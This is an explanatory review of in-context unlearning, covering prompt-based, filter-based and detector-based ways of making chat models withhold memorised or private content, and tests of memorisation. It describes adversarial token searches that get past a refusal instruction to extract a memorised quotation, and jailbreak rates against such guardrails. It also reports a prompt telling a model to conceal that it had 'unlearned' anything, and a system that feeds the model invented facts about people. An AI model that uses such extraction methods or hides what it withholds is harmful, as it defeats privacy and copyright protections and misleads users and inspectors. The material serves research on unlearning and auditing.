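# In-Context Unlearning in Chat Models: Removal or Suppression of Memorised Content

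## What in-context unlearning is and what forgetting could mean

In-context unlearning tries to make a language model act as if it had forgotten something, by changing only its prompt. A company that runs a chatbot might start every conversation with an instruction telling the model not to quote from a certain novel. The technique belongs to machine unlearning, a field that grew out of a legal and practical problem. People and publishers can ask a company to delete their data, but a company that has already trained a model on that data cannot easily comply. Retraining a large model without the data usually costs too much to do on request, while writing a new prompt costs almost nothing and is possible even for a firm that only rents access to someone else's model.

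A prompt does not change a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Everyone in the debate accepts this, but they disagree about whether it matters. If a chatbot reliably does not reproduce a passage when prompted not to, one can say either that it has forgotten the passage in the only sense users will notice, or that the passage is still in the model and the prompt merely hides it. Which description seems right depends on what "forgetting" means for a system that has no files to delete, and researchers have defined it in conflicting ways.

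### Weights, context and the system prompt

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A sampling scheme then picks one token, the program appends it to the sequence, and the model runs again. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, write one such step as g ∘ f_θ, where f_θ is the model with weights θ and g is the sampling scheme. A reply of k tokens takes k such steps. The simplest scheme, greedy decoding, always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt always produces the same reply. Many commercial services instead sample at random from the more probable tokens, so the same prompt can produce different replies.

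The probabilities therefore depend on the weights, which are the same for every user, and on the context, which is everything in the sequence so far. In a chatbot, the context holds more than the user typed. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, print the full input to Llama-2-7B-chat, an open chat model from Meta. The input starts with a marker that opens the user's turn, followed by the system prompt within its own markers, the user's message, and a marker that closes the turn. The system prompt is the set of instructions that the operator places before the user's message in every conversation. The model receives all of this as one string of tokens. The system prompt has no separate channel into the model and no special power over the weights.

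Context can reduce the number of memorised passages that can be extracted from a model while leaving the most firmly memorised ones extractable. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) write P_θ(s | c, p) for the probability that a model with weights θ continues an opening p with its original ending s when context c comes before it. They varied only c, placing either a related or an unrelated document before the openings of 50,000 web passages in tests of three open chat models. Adding a document moved more passages below the study's threshold for extraction than above it, and nearly all the passages that crossed had started close to it. A core of passages stayed extractable whatever came first, and this core grew as the openings lengthened from 32 to 128 tokens. None of the documents told the model to withhold anything, so the result concerns context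 in general and not refusals.

### Two methods with one name

Pawelczyk and two colleagues at Harvard introduced the term for a rather specific trick. In *In-Context Unlearning* (2024), Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju start from a model that someone has fine-tuned, that is, trained further, on labelled examples. In their illustration each example is a person with a score. Alice has a net worth of 30K and the score "positive", Bob has 6K and "neutral", and Alice wants her record gone. The operator writes a prompt in three steps:

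1. Alice's record goes first, with a wrong label drawn at random, say "neutral".
2. A few other records follow with their correct labels, because the wrong label alone tends to push the model too far the other way.
3. The actual query comes last, and the model predicts its label.

The wrong label is meant to cancel the extra confidence that the model gained from training on Alice's record, so that its predictions about her look like those of a model that never trained on it. Her record is part of the forget set, the specified training data whose influence unlearning should remove.

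The second method is an instruction. Schwarzschild and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-chat a system prompt telling it to abstain from giving famous quotes. When a user asked for one, the model apologised and declined. They took the name "in-context unlearning" from the Harvard paper and used the prompt as an example of what a company might do to look compliant. A few machine-chosen tokens in the user's message were enough to make the model give the quotation.

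These two methods have different aims, though people discuss them as if they were one. The wrong-label prompt is meant to imitate a model that never trained on Alice's record, and such a model would still give her a score. The instruction produces a refusal, which a model that had never seen the quotation would have no reason to give. Asked for a famous quote, that model would give a different one or make one up. The wrong-label prompt is also awkward as a privacy tool because Alice's record must stay in the prompt for as long as the operator wants it forgotten. Pawelczyk and colleagues raise the possibility that an attacker could steal it from there. They tested their method on classification and question answering, and leave open whether it can work for free-form text. The dispute over memorised passages is therefore mostly about the instruction.

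### Three tests of memorisation, and what each one misses

Memorised content is text that a model can reproduce exactly or almost exactly because the text was in its training data. Turning this definition into a test has proved difficult.

The most common test is completion. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, count a string as extractable if the model, given text that precedes it in the training data, outputs the string exactly under greedy decoding. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable. To check that the test measures memory and not good guessing, they ran it on two models of similar size, only one of which had trained on the dataset. The model trained on it completed 40% of the test passages, in a sample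 deliberately weighted towards repeated text, while the other completed about 6%, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases.

A negative result on the completion test is much weaker evidence than a positive one. The result depends on the length of the opening. In a larger model, Carlini and colleagues could extract 33% of passages with 50 tokens of opening and 65% with 450. It also depends on the sampling scheme. Hayes and colleagues describe a model that, under greedy decoding, reproduced the first 36 tokens of a passage's 50-token ending, then diverged because the right token ranked second. Under random sampling, the same model produced the whole ending 16.2% of the time. If a single try succeeds with probability q, then n tries succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. At q = 1%, 69 tries are enough for an even chance. An instruction that lowers q without bringing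 it to zero therefore increases the number of tries an attacker needs but doesn't prevent extraction.

The completion test's most relevant weakness for in-context unlearning is that an operator can defeat it by adding a system prompt that makes the model decline. The test then detects no memorised content, even though the model's weights are unchanged.

A second test is whether any prompt produces the text. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) calls this extractable memorisation. In the version that Schwarzschild and colleagues restate, a training text is extractably memorised if an adversary without access to the training data can find a prompt that makes the model output it. One system prompt cannot defeat this test so easily, because the adversary may try others. But the prompt can contain the text, and a model told to repeat a sentence will repeat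 it whether or not it was in the training data. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore require the prompt to be shorter than the text. A failed search also proves little, since a working prompt may exist that nobody has found. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) treats extraction attacks as a loose lower bound on total memorisation and completion as a loose upper bound. Completion under greedy decoding is not strictly an upper bound, though, because it misses passages like the one Hayes and colleagues found.

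The third test compares models trained with and without the text. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the memorisation of a text x as a difference of two averages:

mem(x) = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x)

Accuracy here is the share of tokens in x that a model predicts correctly from the tokens before them. This definition comes closest to the ordinary idea of learning something from a particular source, and *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) still uses it. But applying it takes a great deal of computation. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models for each of three datasets, each model on a random quarter of the documents, which is impractical with a large chat model.

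The measure can also miss memorised text when the data contains many near-copies of it. A news report about a suspended Texas student scored 0.28, while a templated notice about stock options scored 0.04 because the models learned the template from other copies, whether or not this one was present. A famous quotation should score low for the same reason, even though the instruction in the second method is to withhold such quotations.

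### Close to a model that never had the data

The formal definition of unlearning takes up the idea behind the third test, comparison with a model that lacks the data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper that argues for a strict use of the word "unlearning", set it out as follows. Let D be the training data and F the forget set. Training involves chance, so training on D without F yields a distribution over possible models and not one model. Call a model from that distribution Θ_R, the retrained reference, and call the model after unlearning Θ′. Write L(·) for the distribution of a model. Unlearning is exact if

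L(Θ′) = L(Θ_R)

and approximate if, for some chosen measure of distance and some tolerance τ,

Dist(L(Θ′), L(Θ_R)) ≤ τ.

One popular distance measure comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation can reveal about any one record. It requires that for every set of outcomes A, Pr(Θ′ ∈ A) ≤ e^ε · Pr(Θ_R ∈ A) + δ, and that the same inequality hold with Θ′ and Θ_R exchanged. When ε and δ are small, no test can reliably distinguish Θ′ from Θ_R. Pawelczyk and colleagues share the goal of a small distance from the retrained model.

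They differ on what to measure. Yoon and colleagues allow the distance to be measured in parameter space (on the weights) or in behaviour space (on the model's responses to some range of prompts). Measured on the weights, in-context unlearning cannot succeed, because Θ′ is the original model and no prompt changes its distance from the retrained model. Measured on behaviour, the comparison is between P_θ(y | x, x₀), the original model's reply y to a user's message x when an extra text x₀ is in the prompt, and the retrained model's reply to x alone. That distance could be small. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), also writes in-context unlearning as P_θ(y | x, x₀), with the same θ and one more input.

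Whether the difference from the reference is small depends on which messages are compared. A prompted model may match the reference on everything an ordinary customer types but differ on a string that an attacker found by automatic search. An instruction to refuse can make the model differ even with ordinary customers, because the reference would have answered them.

Yoon and colleagues allow behaviour space in their definition of unlearning, but they class prompt-side methods as external filters because the weights have not changed. They can reconcile the two positions because their definition requires unlearning to return an updated model, and a prompt does not return one. A defender of prompts would answer that people use the model together with its prompt, and that this combination has changed. The formula does not determine which side is right.

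A chatbot can also match the reference exactly, and so meet the formal definition of unlearning, yet still recite the passage. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models from scratch, collected the 50-token sequences they could complete, deleted those sequences from the data and trained again. The new models still completed about 40% of them, because near-copies and shorter fragments remained in the data and some sequences were simple patterns such as counting. With a stricter filter that also removed partial matches, the share fell to about 1%.

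For most large models, training a reference model without the data to be forgotten is too expensive. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem with a benchmark about invented people. GPT-4 wrote profiles of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. A model can know about these authors only from fine-tuning on the profiles, and fine-tuning a second copy without some of them as the reference takes little compute. The forget set holds 2, 10 or 20 authors. For each question about a forgotten author, the benchmark computes a truth ratio, which is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrased right answer, with a correction for length. A statistical test then compares the distribution of these ratios in the unlearned model with the distribution in the reference. Before any unlearning, the test distinguishes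 the two models, with a p-value near 10⁻¹⁹ in one example. A high p-value counts as good forgetting, though it shows only that this test found no difference.

*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models. The five researchers who created TOFU, and who later wrote the famous-quotes paper, left out in-context unlearning, which in their view "amounts to a form of prompt engineering" and gives no real privacy. But the truth ratio is calculated from output probabilities, not weights, so a good enough prompt could in principle pass. Yoon and colleagues report that several later papers use TOFU without the reference and check only that the old answer no longer appears, a test on which a blanket refusal scores very well.

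This habit conflates two aims, removal and suppression. Removal means eliminating the forget set's influence from the model. Suppression means keeping content out of the outputs, though it may remain in the model. Ren and colleagues classify methods by which aim their designers intend, and they count in-context unlearning as suppression, although Pawelczyk and colleagues wrote of removing a training point's influence. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction and add that a model is not a database. It has no entry for a given training example that an engineer could find and delete, so strict removal usually means training a new model on different data.

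A prompt that works can count as forgetting if we measure behaviour, at least for the messages tested, but no prompt can count if we measure the weights, because prompting doesn't change them. Bogen and colleagues treat removal and suppression as separate goals rather than choosing one measure for both, and the law may also distinguish between the two.

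## The view that behaving as if the data were never seen is enough

On this view, a chatbot has forgotten a passage when none of its users can tell that it was trained on it. Defenders of the view think that what remains in the weights doesn't matter to a person who asked for her record to be deleted, because strangers can read the record only if the model outputs it.

*Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest argument for this view. A guardrail is a prompt or filter around a model that changes what users receive without changing the weights. Many companies offer their models only through an API, an interface that takes in text and sends back text, so customers see only the outputs. If two systems give the same replies, a customer cannot tell whether the company retrained the model, altered its weights or added a sentence to the prompt.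 If the company has already published the weights, unlearning may be pointless, since anyone who downloaded the old version still has the data. So unlearning is worth doing only while the weights are private, when people outside the company can get only outputs.

This is a good argument, but it covers only people outside the company, and only while the weights stay private. Thaker and colleagues also assume that the user is "honest but curious". She asks ordinary questions about the withheld material, but she does not search for strange strings that break the prompt or adapt her next question to the last reply. API access alone doesn't guarantee such a user. The machine-chosen tokens that got a famous quotation out of Llama-2 went in through the user's message, and researchers have also extracted training text from deployed models. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction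 in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*. They consider suppression sufficient against casual extraction, and for copyrighted text under standard conditions, but insufficient against a systematic search.

So the view needs evidence that a prompted model behaves like one that was never trained on the data, at least for honest users. The first experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now old.

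### Hiding a record from a statistical test

Pawelczyk and colleagues aimed for something harder than refusal. Their wrong-label prompt should leave the model no more confident about a record than a model that never trained on it. The prompt starts with all the records to be forgotten, each with its label flipped, followed by two, four or six correctly labelled training examples and then the query. For question answering, the wrong label is an answer picked at random from elsewhere in the dataset.

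To check whether this works they built a test, LiRA-Forget, out of an existing attack that guesses whether a record was in a model's training data. A tester receives a model and has to choose between two hypotheses: either the model never trained on the forget set F, or it trained on F and someone then applied unlearning. The tester looks at the model's loss ℓ on each record in F, which is low when the model is confident of the true label, and computes

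Λ = ∏ p_unlearned(ℓ(x, y)) / ∏ p_retrained(ℓ(x, y)),

where both products run over the records (x, y) in F. The numerator is the likelihood of these losses for an unlearned model, and the denominator is their likelihood for a model that never had the records. A large Λ suggests unlearning. Likelihood ratios are the natural choice here because the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, proves that no other test catches more true cases at a given rate of false alarms. (Strictly, the lemma applies to the ratio for the whole model. Nobody can compute that, so the losses stand in for it.)

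To estimate the two distributions, Pawelczyk and colleagues fine-tuned ten "shadow models" on random subsets of the data, so that each forget set was included for five models and left out for the other five. They applied unlearning to the five that had seen it, measured both groups' confidence on the forgotten records, and fitted a bell curve to each group. They then set the threshold on Λ so that the tester raised a false alarm 1% of the time, and measured how often it correctly detected unlearned records. If unlearning is perfect, the tester can only guess, so its rate of correct detection will also be 1%.

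The experiments used Bloom, an open model family, in sizes from 560 million parameters upwards, and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2. Each model was fine-tuned on 25,000 examples from one of four datasets: film reviews, product reviews, news stories, or SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension questions. The prompt was compared with gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to increase the model's error on the examples to be forgotten. In 14 of 16 comparisons, the prompt left the tester closer to random guessing than gradient ascent did. With five or ten deletions, gradient ascent did worse than leaving the model unchanged.

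In-context unlearning's advantage over gradient ascent was surprising because prompting cannot change a model's weights. However, gradient ascent was a crude baseline, and the only one available for language models at the time. Gradient ascent also kept better accuracy on unrelated test examples when there were few deletions, but at 20 deletions its accuracy collapsed while that of in-context unlearning held steady.

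The SQuAD results are less favourable. With ten deletions, the prompt lowered the tester's detection rate from 0.0247 to 0.0140, where guessing would give 0.01. This removed nearly three-quarters of the excess over guessing, but the model's accuracy fell from 72.2% to 60.3%. With five deletions, the detection rate fell from 0.0241 to 0.0183 and accuracy from 72.0% to 68.7%. Even without unlearning, the tester caught fewer than three cases in a hundred, so there was very little leakage to hide, far less than when a model recites a quotation on request. Differences this small are also hard to measure with only five shadow models on each side.

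The effect depends on flipping the label of the forgotten record and on including enough correct examples. When the experimenters kept that record's true label, the benefit largely disappeared. When they flipped the label of a random other record, the result was clearly worse at low false-alarm rates. With only two correct examples, the wrong label lowered the model's confidence too far, and the tester found the forgotten record more easily than before.

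Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that the method "practically eliminates a training point's influence on the model output". Their results roughly support this for sentiment labels and short answers while the prompt is in place. But they never tested the method on memorised passages, which are much harder. Flipping one label changes one probability, while a 50-token passage gives the model 50 places to fall back on what it learned, and it isn't obvious what the "wrong label" for a paragraph would be. The method has also done poorly on longer answers. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested it on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, and found that the method's score for resembling the retrained reference fell from 0.405 with two forgotten authors to 0.006 with twenty.

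They also never ran LiRA-Forget on a model after removing the prompt. Without the prompt the model is the original one, so the detection rate on SQuAD would return to 0.0247. Anyone who removes or overrides the instructions can restore the behaviour, which *DUET* (2026), a paper on training a model to imitate its own prompted behaviour, lists as a general weakness of in-context methods. A defender of the view can reply that the operator controls the prompt and customers cannot remove it. That seems right for an API, but it makes forgetting a property of the service, since the model inside it still retains the data.

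Pawelczyk and colleagues themselves suggest using the prompt as a patch until the company can update or retrain the model. Its memory and time requirements suit temporary use. Unlearning one example from Llama-2 with the prompt took about 30 GB of GPU memory, against 65 GB for gradient ascent, so a cheaper machine could do it. But gradient ascent is done once, while the prompt adds time to every query. With 20 deletions in the prompt, an answer took 1.64 seconds, against 0.40 for the model that gradient ascent had altered.

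### What a sentence in the prompt can and cannot do

Thaker and colleagues tested an even simpler approach. They tried plain instructions and filters on three benchmarks that other researchers had used to evaluate fine-tuning methods.

The first benchmark tested knowledge of Harry Potter. Eldan and Russinovich had fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat to forget the books, then asked it 300 questions and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 0 to 5 for familiarity with the series. Thaker and colleagues replaced the fine-tuning with an instruction before each question. It told the model to unlearn the series, to answer "as if you never knew about it", and to tell nobody that it had unlearned anything. This halved the familiarity score of Llama-2-7B, but 20 steps of fine-tuning lowered it further. With the same instruction, the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 scored lower than the smaller model did after those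 20 steps, and GPT-4 scored lower than every Llama-2 model, including the fine-tuned ones.

Comparing a prompted GPT-4 with a fine-tuned 7B model isn't quite fair, as they acknowledge. The trend is still informative, because a prompt works only as well as the model follows instructions, and models have become much better at that since 2024. GPT-4's behaviour is a bigger problem for the view, because it got its low familiarity score by refusing to answer questions about Harry Potter, although the instruction had told it not to reveal that it had unlearned anything. Such a refusal gets a familiarity score at least as low as an answer from a model that had never read the books.

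The instruction also lowered accuracy on some tests unrelated to Harry Potter. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense in which the model picks the best of four endings for a short description, Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell from 0.577 to 0.189, which is worse than guessing. Fine-tuning lowered it only to 0.557. Accuracy on ARC-easy fell from 0.744 to 0.639, while ARC-challenge and OpenBookQA scores barely changed. Thaker and colleagues suspect that such models are very sensitive to how a question is put. A model that had never been trained on the books would not have shown such a drop on HellaSwag, so on that test the prompted model was much further from the retrained reference than the original was.

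On TOFU, a one-line prompt did not change the replies. Thaker and colleagues then filtered the model's output instead. A second program read each reply and blocked it if it contained information about any author on a list of those to be forgotten. With GPT-4 as the filter, the system withheld between 92% and 97.5% of the answers about forgotten authors and still answered more than 99% of the other questions correctly. Base Llama-2-7B was a poor filter. With ten authors on the list, it blocked so much that only about 10% of the answers about other authors got through correctly. A small classifier trained on top of the same model fixed most of this overblocking.

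A plain search for the authors' names worked about as well as GPT-4. It withheld at least 92% of the forgotten answers and did not interfere with anything else. This result reflects the design of TOFU more than the merits of filtering, because nearly every question in the benchmark contains the name of exactly one author. Real passages seldom include such a label. The opening of a memorised news article, for example, may not name the newspaper or the journalist.

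The filters would also fail TOFU's own statistical comparison with the retrained reference. For the name search, the comparison can't be computed, because the truth ratio divides by the probability of a correct answer, most correct answers contain the author's name, and the filter sets their probability to zero. Thaker and colleagues reply, correctly, that API users don't have both models to compare. But although a user can no longer see the forgotten facts, she may well see that the system is hiding something. The standard has weakened from behaving as if the data were never seen to not showing the data. That may be enough for a publisher worried about copies, but it poorly serves someone who doesn't want others to know that she was in the data at all, since a refusal that appears only for her name could reveal it.

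The third benchmark, WMDP, consists of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that stand in for knowledge useful in making weapons. Filtering the output is useless here because the output is a single letter, so the filter checked the question instead. If it classified the question as too specialised for a general college exam, it instructed the model to give a random wrong answer. Accuracy on the biology questions fell from 63.7% to 47.5%. RMU, a method that changes the weights, lowered it to 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. On the chemistry questions, the filter lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 35.3%, while RMU had no effect.

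Thaker and colleagues did not try to break any of these guardrails, and they say that methods relying on prompts alone may be easier to break because the data is still in the model. They recommend prompts as a stopgap and as a baseline that methods requiring more computation should beat.

### Detecting the question first

Later systems keep the instruction but no longer send it with every query. *DRAGON* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, ICLR 2026) puts a detector in front of the model to check whether a query is about forgotten material. If it isn't, the query goes through unchanged. If it is, a second model writes step-by-step guidance for that query, and the main model receives the query with the guidance and a relevant policy.

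For private records, the detector adds up three numbers:

f(x) = EM(x) + max sim(x, u) + I(p(x) > τ₁).

EM(x) is 1 if the query x contains a listed name and 0 otherwise. The middle term is the similarity between x and the closest stored paraphrase u of a forbidden question. The last term is 1 if a trained classifier gives x a probability above τ₁ of being about private data. The system intervenes when the total exceeds a threshold. Wang and colleagues report thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9 for TOFU, so a listed name is enough to trigger it. The detector finds 100% of the forbidden TOFU questions, but some of that success must come from the same feature of the benchmark that made a plain name search work well.

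When the detector fires on a TOFU question, the system also makes up facts for the model to use. When asked what the parents of one invented author did for a living, the original model correctly answers that his father was a florist and his mother a game developer. With DRAGON, the model answers that they were a writer and a police officer. This is closer than a refusal to what a model without the data would do, but it means that the company is deliberately giving out false statements about people.

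The detector solves most of the HellaSwag problem. Wang and colleagues compared a prompt that lists the forgotten authors in every query with the same prompt sent only when a classifier flagged the question. With 20 authors to forget, the model could answer about 4% of the questions about other authors when every query included the prompt. When the prompt was sent selectively, it could answer 85%, compared with 87% for the original model. Since the prompt was the same, the whole gain came from sending it selectively. DRAGON's own detector for WMDP mistakenly flags only 3.75% of HellaSwag questions.

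DRAGON also does much better than the earlier guardrails on WMDP. With Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, it cut accuracy on the biology questions from 64.3% to 25.3%, about what guessing would give, while accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell only from 59.0% to 58.9%. An idealised version of the label-flipping prompt, applied only to the questions it should target, cut biology accuracy to 51.1%. DRAGON also resists at least one well-known jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's restrictions. The jailbreak succeeded 76% of the time on the original Zephyr and 17% of the time with DRAGON.

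Wang and colleagues also tested DRAGON on MUSE, which matters more for memorised text. In this benchmark, a model has to forget the Harry Potter books or a set of news articles. MUSE measures how closely the model reproduces the original text and, separately, how well it answers questions about the content. It also includes a model retrained without the material, which researchers can compare with DRAGON to check whether it behaves "as if the data were never seen".

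| MUSE measure | Original model | Retrained without the data | With DRAGON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books: verbatim text | 99.8 | 14.3 | 10.5 |
| Books: knowledge of content | 59.4 | 28.9 | 1.7 |
| News: verbatim text | 58.4 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| News: knowledge of content | 63.9 | 33.1 | 0.0 |

The fall from 99.8 to 10.5 is the best evidence in this group that a system that leaves the weights unchanged can stop a model from reciting a book to ordinary users. It fills the largest gap in the 2024 work. The knowledge scores support the view less well. A model that never trained on the news articles still scores 33.1 on questions about them, presumably because it can guess and because it picked up related facts elsewhere. With DRAGON, the score is 0.0. This counts as success under MUSE, which only requires a score no higher than the retrained model's. But if the aim is to behave like the retrained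 model, 0.0 is about as far below 33.1 as the original model's 63.9 was above it.

The same thing happens on TOFU. Wang and colleagues use a deviation score, where lower is better, that combines overlap with the true answers about forgotten authors and loss of overlap on everyone else. With 20 forgotten authors, DRAGON scores 26.5 and the retrained model 39.7. So DRAGON scores better than a model that never saw the data, which makes little sense if the goal is to match that model. With the base versions of Qwen2.5, another open model family, DRAGON produced empty replies on this task, which have no overlap with any answer.

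Other systems that leave the weights unchanged have come closer to the reference. In *GUARD* (2025), which restricts what a model can write during generation, Llama-2-7B's overlap with the forgotten TOFU answers was 0.391, against 0.408 for the retrained model. TOFU's statistical test found no significant difference between the two at the usual 5% level (p = 0.16). *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) presents a method that steers the model's internal activations while it runs. On the smallest TOFU forget set, this method brought the output distribution closer to that of a model never trained on that set than any of 16 rival methods did. Neither system unlearns through a prompt, so they support the view about behaviour more than in-context unlearning. They show that the view's original standard is within reach on a small benchmark, without settling for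 refusals.

### Keeping the data in order to hide it

A company that uses the label-flipping prompt has to keep the person's record, whereas deletion would usually remove it. This is hard to avoid, because flipping the label of a random record instead worked less well in the experiment. Gupta and colleagues also list having to include the targeted information in the prompt as one of the method's constraints.

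An instruction needs less information about the content to be forgotten. "Harry Potter" is enough to identify the books, and the operator can keep those two words without raising privacy concerns. Private people are harder to handle because the filters that worked on TOFU needed a list of names, and a list of everyone who has asked a company to forget them is itself sensitive.

DRAGON reduces the problem without removing it. When a deletion request comes in, a model on the company's own machines paraphrases the forbidden questions. For private records, the system stores only embeddings of these paraphrases (lists of numbers that represent their meaning), never the answers. But it still needs the names for exact matching. For MUSE, Wang and colleagues trained the detector on segments of the text to be forgotten and stored summaries of it, so the operator must keep a copy of that text at least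 until the detector is built. They say the store must be highly trustworthy and carefully controlled.

*ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) goes further and discards the forget data. The system sorts the data into clusters by meaning, has a language model write one refusal rule in plain English for each cluster, and keeps only the rules and each cluster's average embedding. When a query lies near any of these averages, a language model reads the nearby rules and checks whether any of them applies. New unlearning requests add new rules, and the company can drop a request by deleting its rules.

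ICCU works better than one might expect from such a compressed record. On TOFU with 20 forgotten authors, it refused 92.5% of the forbidden questions and 0.6% of the others, while a guardrail filter adapted from Thaker and colleagues refused 50.7% and 14.8%. A classifier trained directly on the forget data caught every forbidden question in English but only 11.5% in Portuguese, where ICCU still caught 92.5%. The knowledge stays in the weights, as Pan and Wang state in their limitations.

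They also say that nobody can recover the original samples from the rules and averages. This is plausible for a rule like the one they print from WMDP, which covers requests for detailed instructions on making hazardous agents. It is less reassuring for a private person, because a rule that applies only to questions about her has to describe her well enough to distinguish her from other people.

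## The view that content left in the weights has not been unlearned

Thaker and colleagues judged prompts by what an honest customer would see, whereas Schwarzschild and colleagues worry about a dishonest company. As rules on training data tighten, a firm that has trained on protected text gains a motive to make this hard to prove, and a system prompt is about the easiest way to do it. The firm could tell its chatbot not to quote the text. When an inspector ran the completion test, the chatbot would decline, and the inspector would conclude that the model had memorised nothing. Schwarzschild and colleagues call this an "illusion of compliance". They criticise the completion test because it gives the same result for a model that lacks the text and one instructed to withhold it, but they don't accuse any company of exploiting this.

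They also don't think that training on a text is wrong in itself. They write that a comedian who tells someone else's jokes is stealing, while a beginner who studies tapes of great comedians is doing nothing wrong. On this view, it would be too strict to penalise a company for every text in its training data, and too lenient to rely on a test that a new system prompt can defeat, so they want to measure whether the wording is still in the model.

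### The adversarial compression ratio

Their proposal is the adversarial compression ratio (ACR), which is the length of a text divided by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model output it exactly:

ACR(M, y) = |y| / |x*|, where x* is the shortest x such that M(x) = y.

Here y is a text from the training data, M(x) is the model's reply to the prompt x under greedy decoding, and the bars denote length in tokens. (Schwarzschild and colleagues describe the ratio as input to output in their introduction, but their formula and results use output to input.) They count a text as memorised if its ratio is above 1. A 20-token sentence has an ACR of 5 if the shortest prompt that produces it is 4 tokens long. A prompt that contains the whole sentence can't raise the ratio above 1.

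The idea comes from data compression. Suppose two people have copies of the same model, and one wants to send the other a 20-token sentence. If she can send just 4 tokens and he can recover the sentence by running the model on them, the rest must have come from the model. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that the weights store the sentence. That doesn't necessarily follow, because a short request to count from 1 to 1,000 also has a very high compression ratio, although the model may have memorised only how to count. Schwarzschild (2024), in *Rethinking LLM memorization*, a summary for a wider audience, puts such prompts in a grey area and says the definition is mainly for creative works. In the group's tests, random strings and news articles newer than the models never had a ratio above 1.

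The threshold of 1 is a choice, and one could instead require the model to do better than an ordinary compression program. When Schwarzschild and colleagues applied this standard to the open model Pythia-1.4B, using SMAZ, a program that works well on short strings, far fewer texts counted as memorised. They are happy for regulators and lawyers to adjust the threshold. Schwarzschild expects courts to treat the ratio as one piece of evidence among others rather than as decisive.

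Nobody can try every possible prompt, so the group estimates the ratio with a search procedure called MINIPROMPT:

1. The search starts with five random tokens and improves them in up to 200 steps. At each step, the program uses the model's gradients, which indicate how changes to the input would affect the probability of the target text, to pick promising replacements for each token. It tries a batch of single replacements and keeps the best one.
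2. If the model outputs the target exactly, the search starts again with a prompt one token shorter.
3. If the steps run out first, the search starts again with a prompt five tokens longer and a larger number of steps.
4. The search ends when the next length is no shorter than one that has already worked, or no longer than one that has already failed.

For example, if the search succeeds with 5 tokens and with 4 but fails with 3, the next length to try would be 8. The program already has a shorter prompt, so it stops and reports 4.

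Anyone who has the model can check a prompt found this way by running it once. The program may miss a shorter prompt, so the reported ratio is only a lower bound on the true one. The test can therefore provide evidence that a model has memorised a text, but it can't rule out memorisation.

The search is also slow. For models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, it took between a few minutes and about ten hours per text on one graphics card, and larger models needed four cards. *Evaluating LLM Memorization Using Soft Token Sparsity* treats this amount of computation as the key limitation of the approach and proposes a substitute that needs less of it, a search over "soft" prompts, which are lists of numbers that need not correspond to real tokens. Schwarzschild and colleagues had avoided soft prompts because it is unclear how much information one contains, so its length can't be compared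 with the length of a text.

Compressibility may not work as a measure of memorisation for individual texts. *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization* reports that earlier attempts in this line of research gave no reliable quantitative measure, and finds a more robust pattern by measuring sets of texts together. A measure for sets is of limited use to a publisher who wants to know about one passage.

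### The famous-quotes experiment

To test Llama-2-7B-chat with a system prompt, Schwarzschild and colleagues had to modify the method slightly. They kept a fixed request for a famous quote in the user's message and searched for extra tokens to add after it. In their printed example, the target was a 16-word quotation that begins "Imperfection is beauty".

With no system prompt, two added tokens were enough to make the model answer with that quotation. Its 16 words take up at least 16 tokens, so the ratio is at least 8. This counts only the two added tokens as the prompt, as Schwarzschild and colleagues do. Counting the request too would make the ratio much lower, though still above 1.

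They then put the instruction "Abstain from giving famous quote" in the system prompt. The model apologised and declined, even when the user's message contained the two tokens that had worked before. An inspector who retried the earlier successful prompt would have concluded that the quotation was gone.

In the last stage, they left the instruction in place and ran the search again. It found a different string of tokens, nearly as short as the old one, that made the model give the same quotation when included in the user's message. The instruction had blocked the old string but not every prompt that led to the quotation.

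Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated this with five quotations and reported an average ratio of 6.54 with the instruction and 4.74 without it. A higher ratio means a shorter prompt, so on these figures the instruction made the quotations easier to elicit. But in the next sentence they write that the instruction seems to make compression slightly harder. Either the figures are in the wrong order or the sentence is wrong, and the rest of the paper doesn't show which.

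The practical difference is small. For a quotation of 30 tokens, a ratio of 6.54 corresponds to a prompt of about 4.6 tokens, and a ratio of 4.74 to a prompt of about 6.3 tokens. It is still unknown whether the instruction makes the prompt an attacker needs roughly two tokens longer or shorter. Both averages are well above 1, and Schwarzschild and colleagues state that the ratio also stayed above 1 for each of the five quotations.

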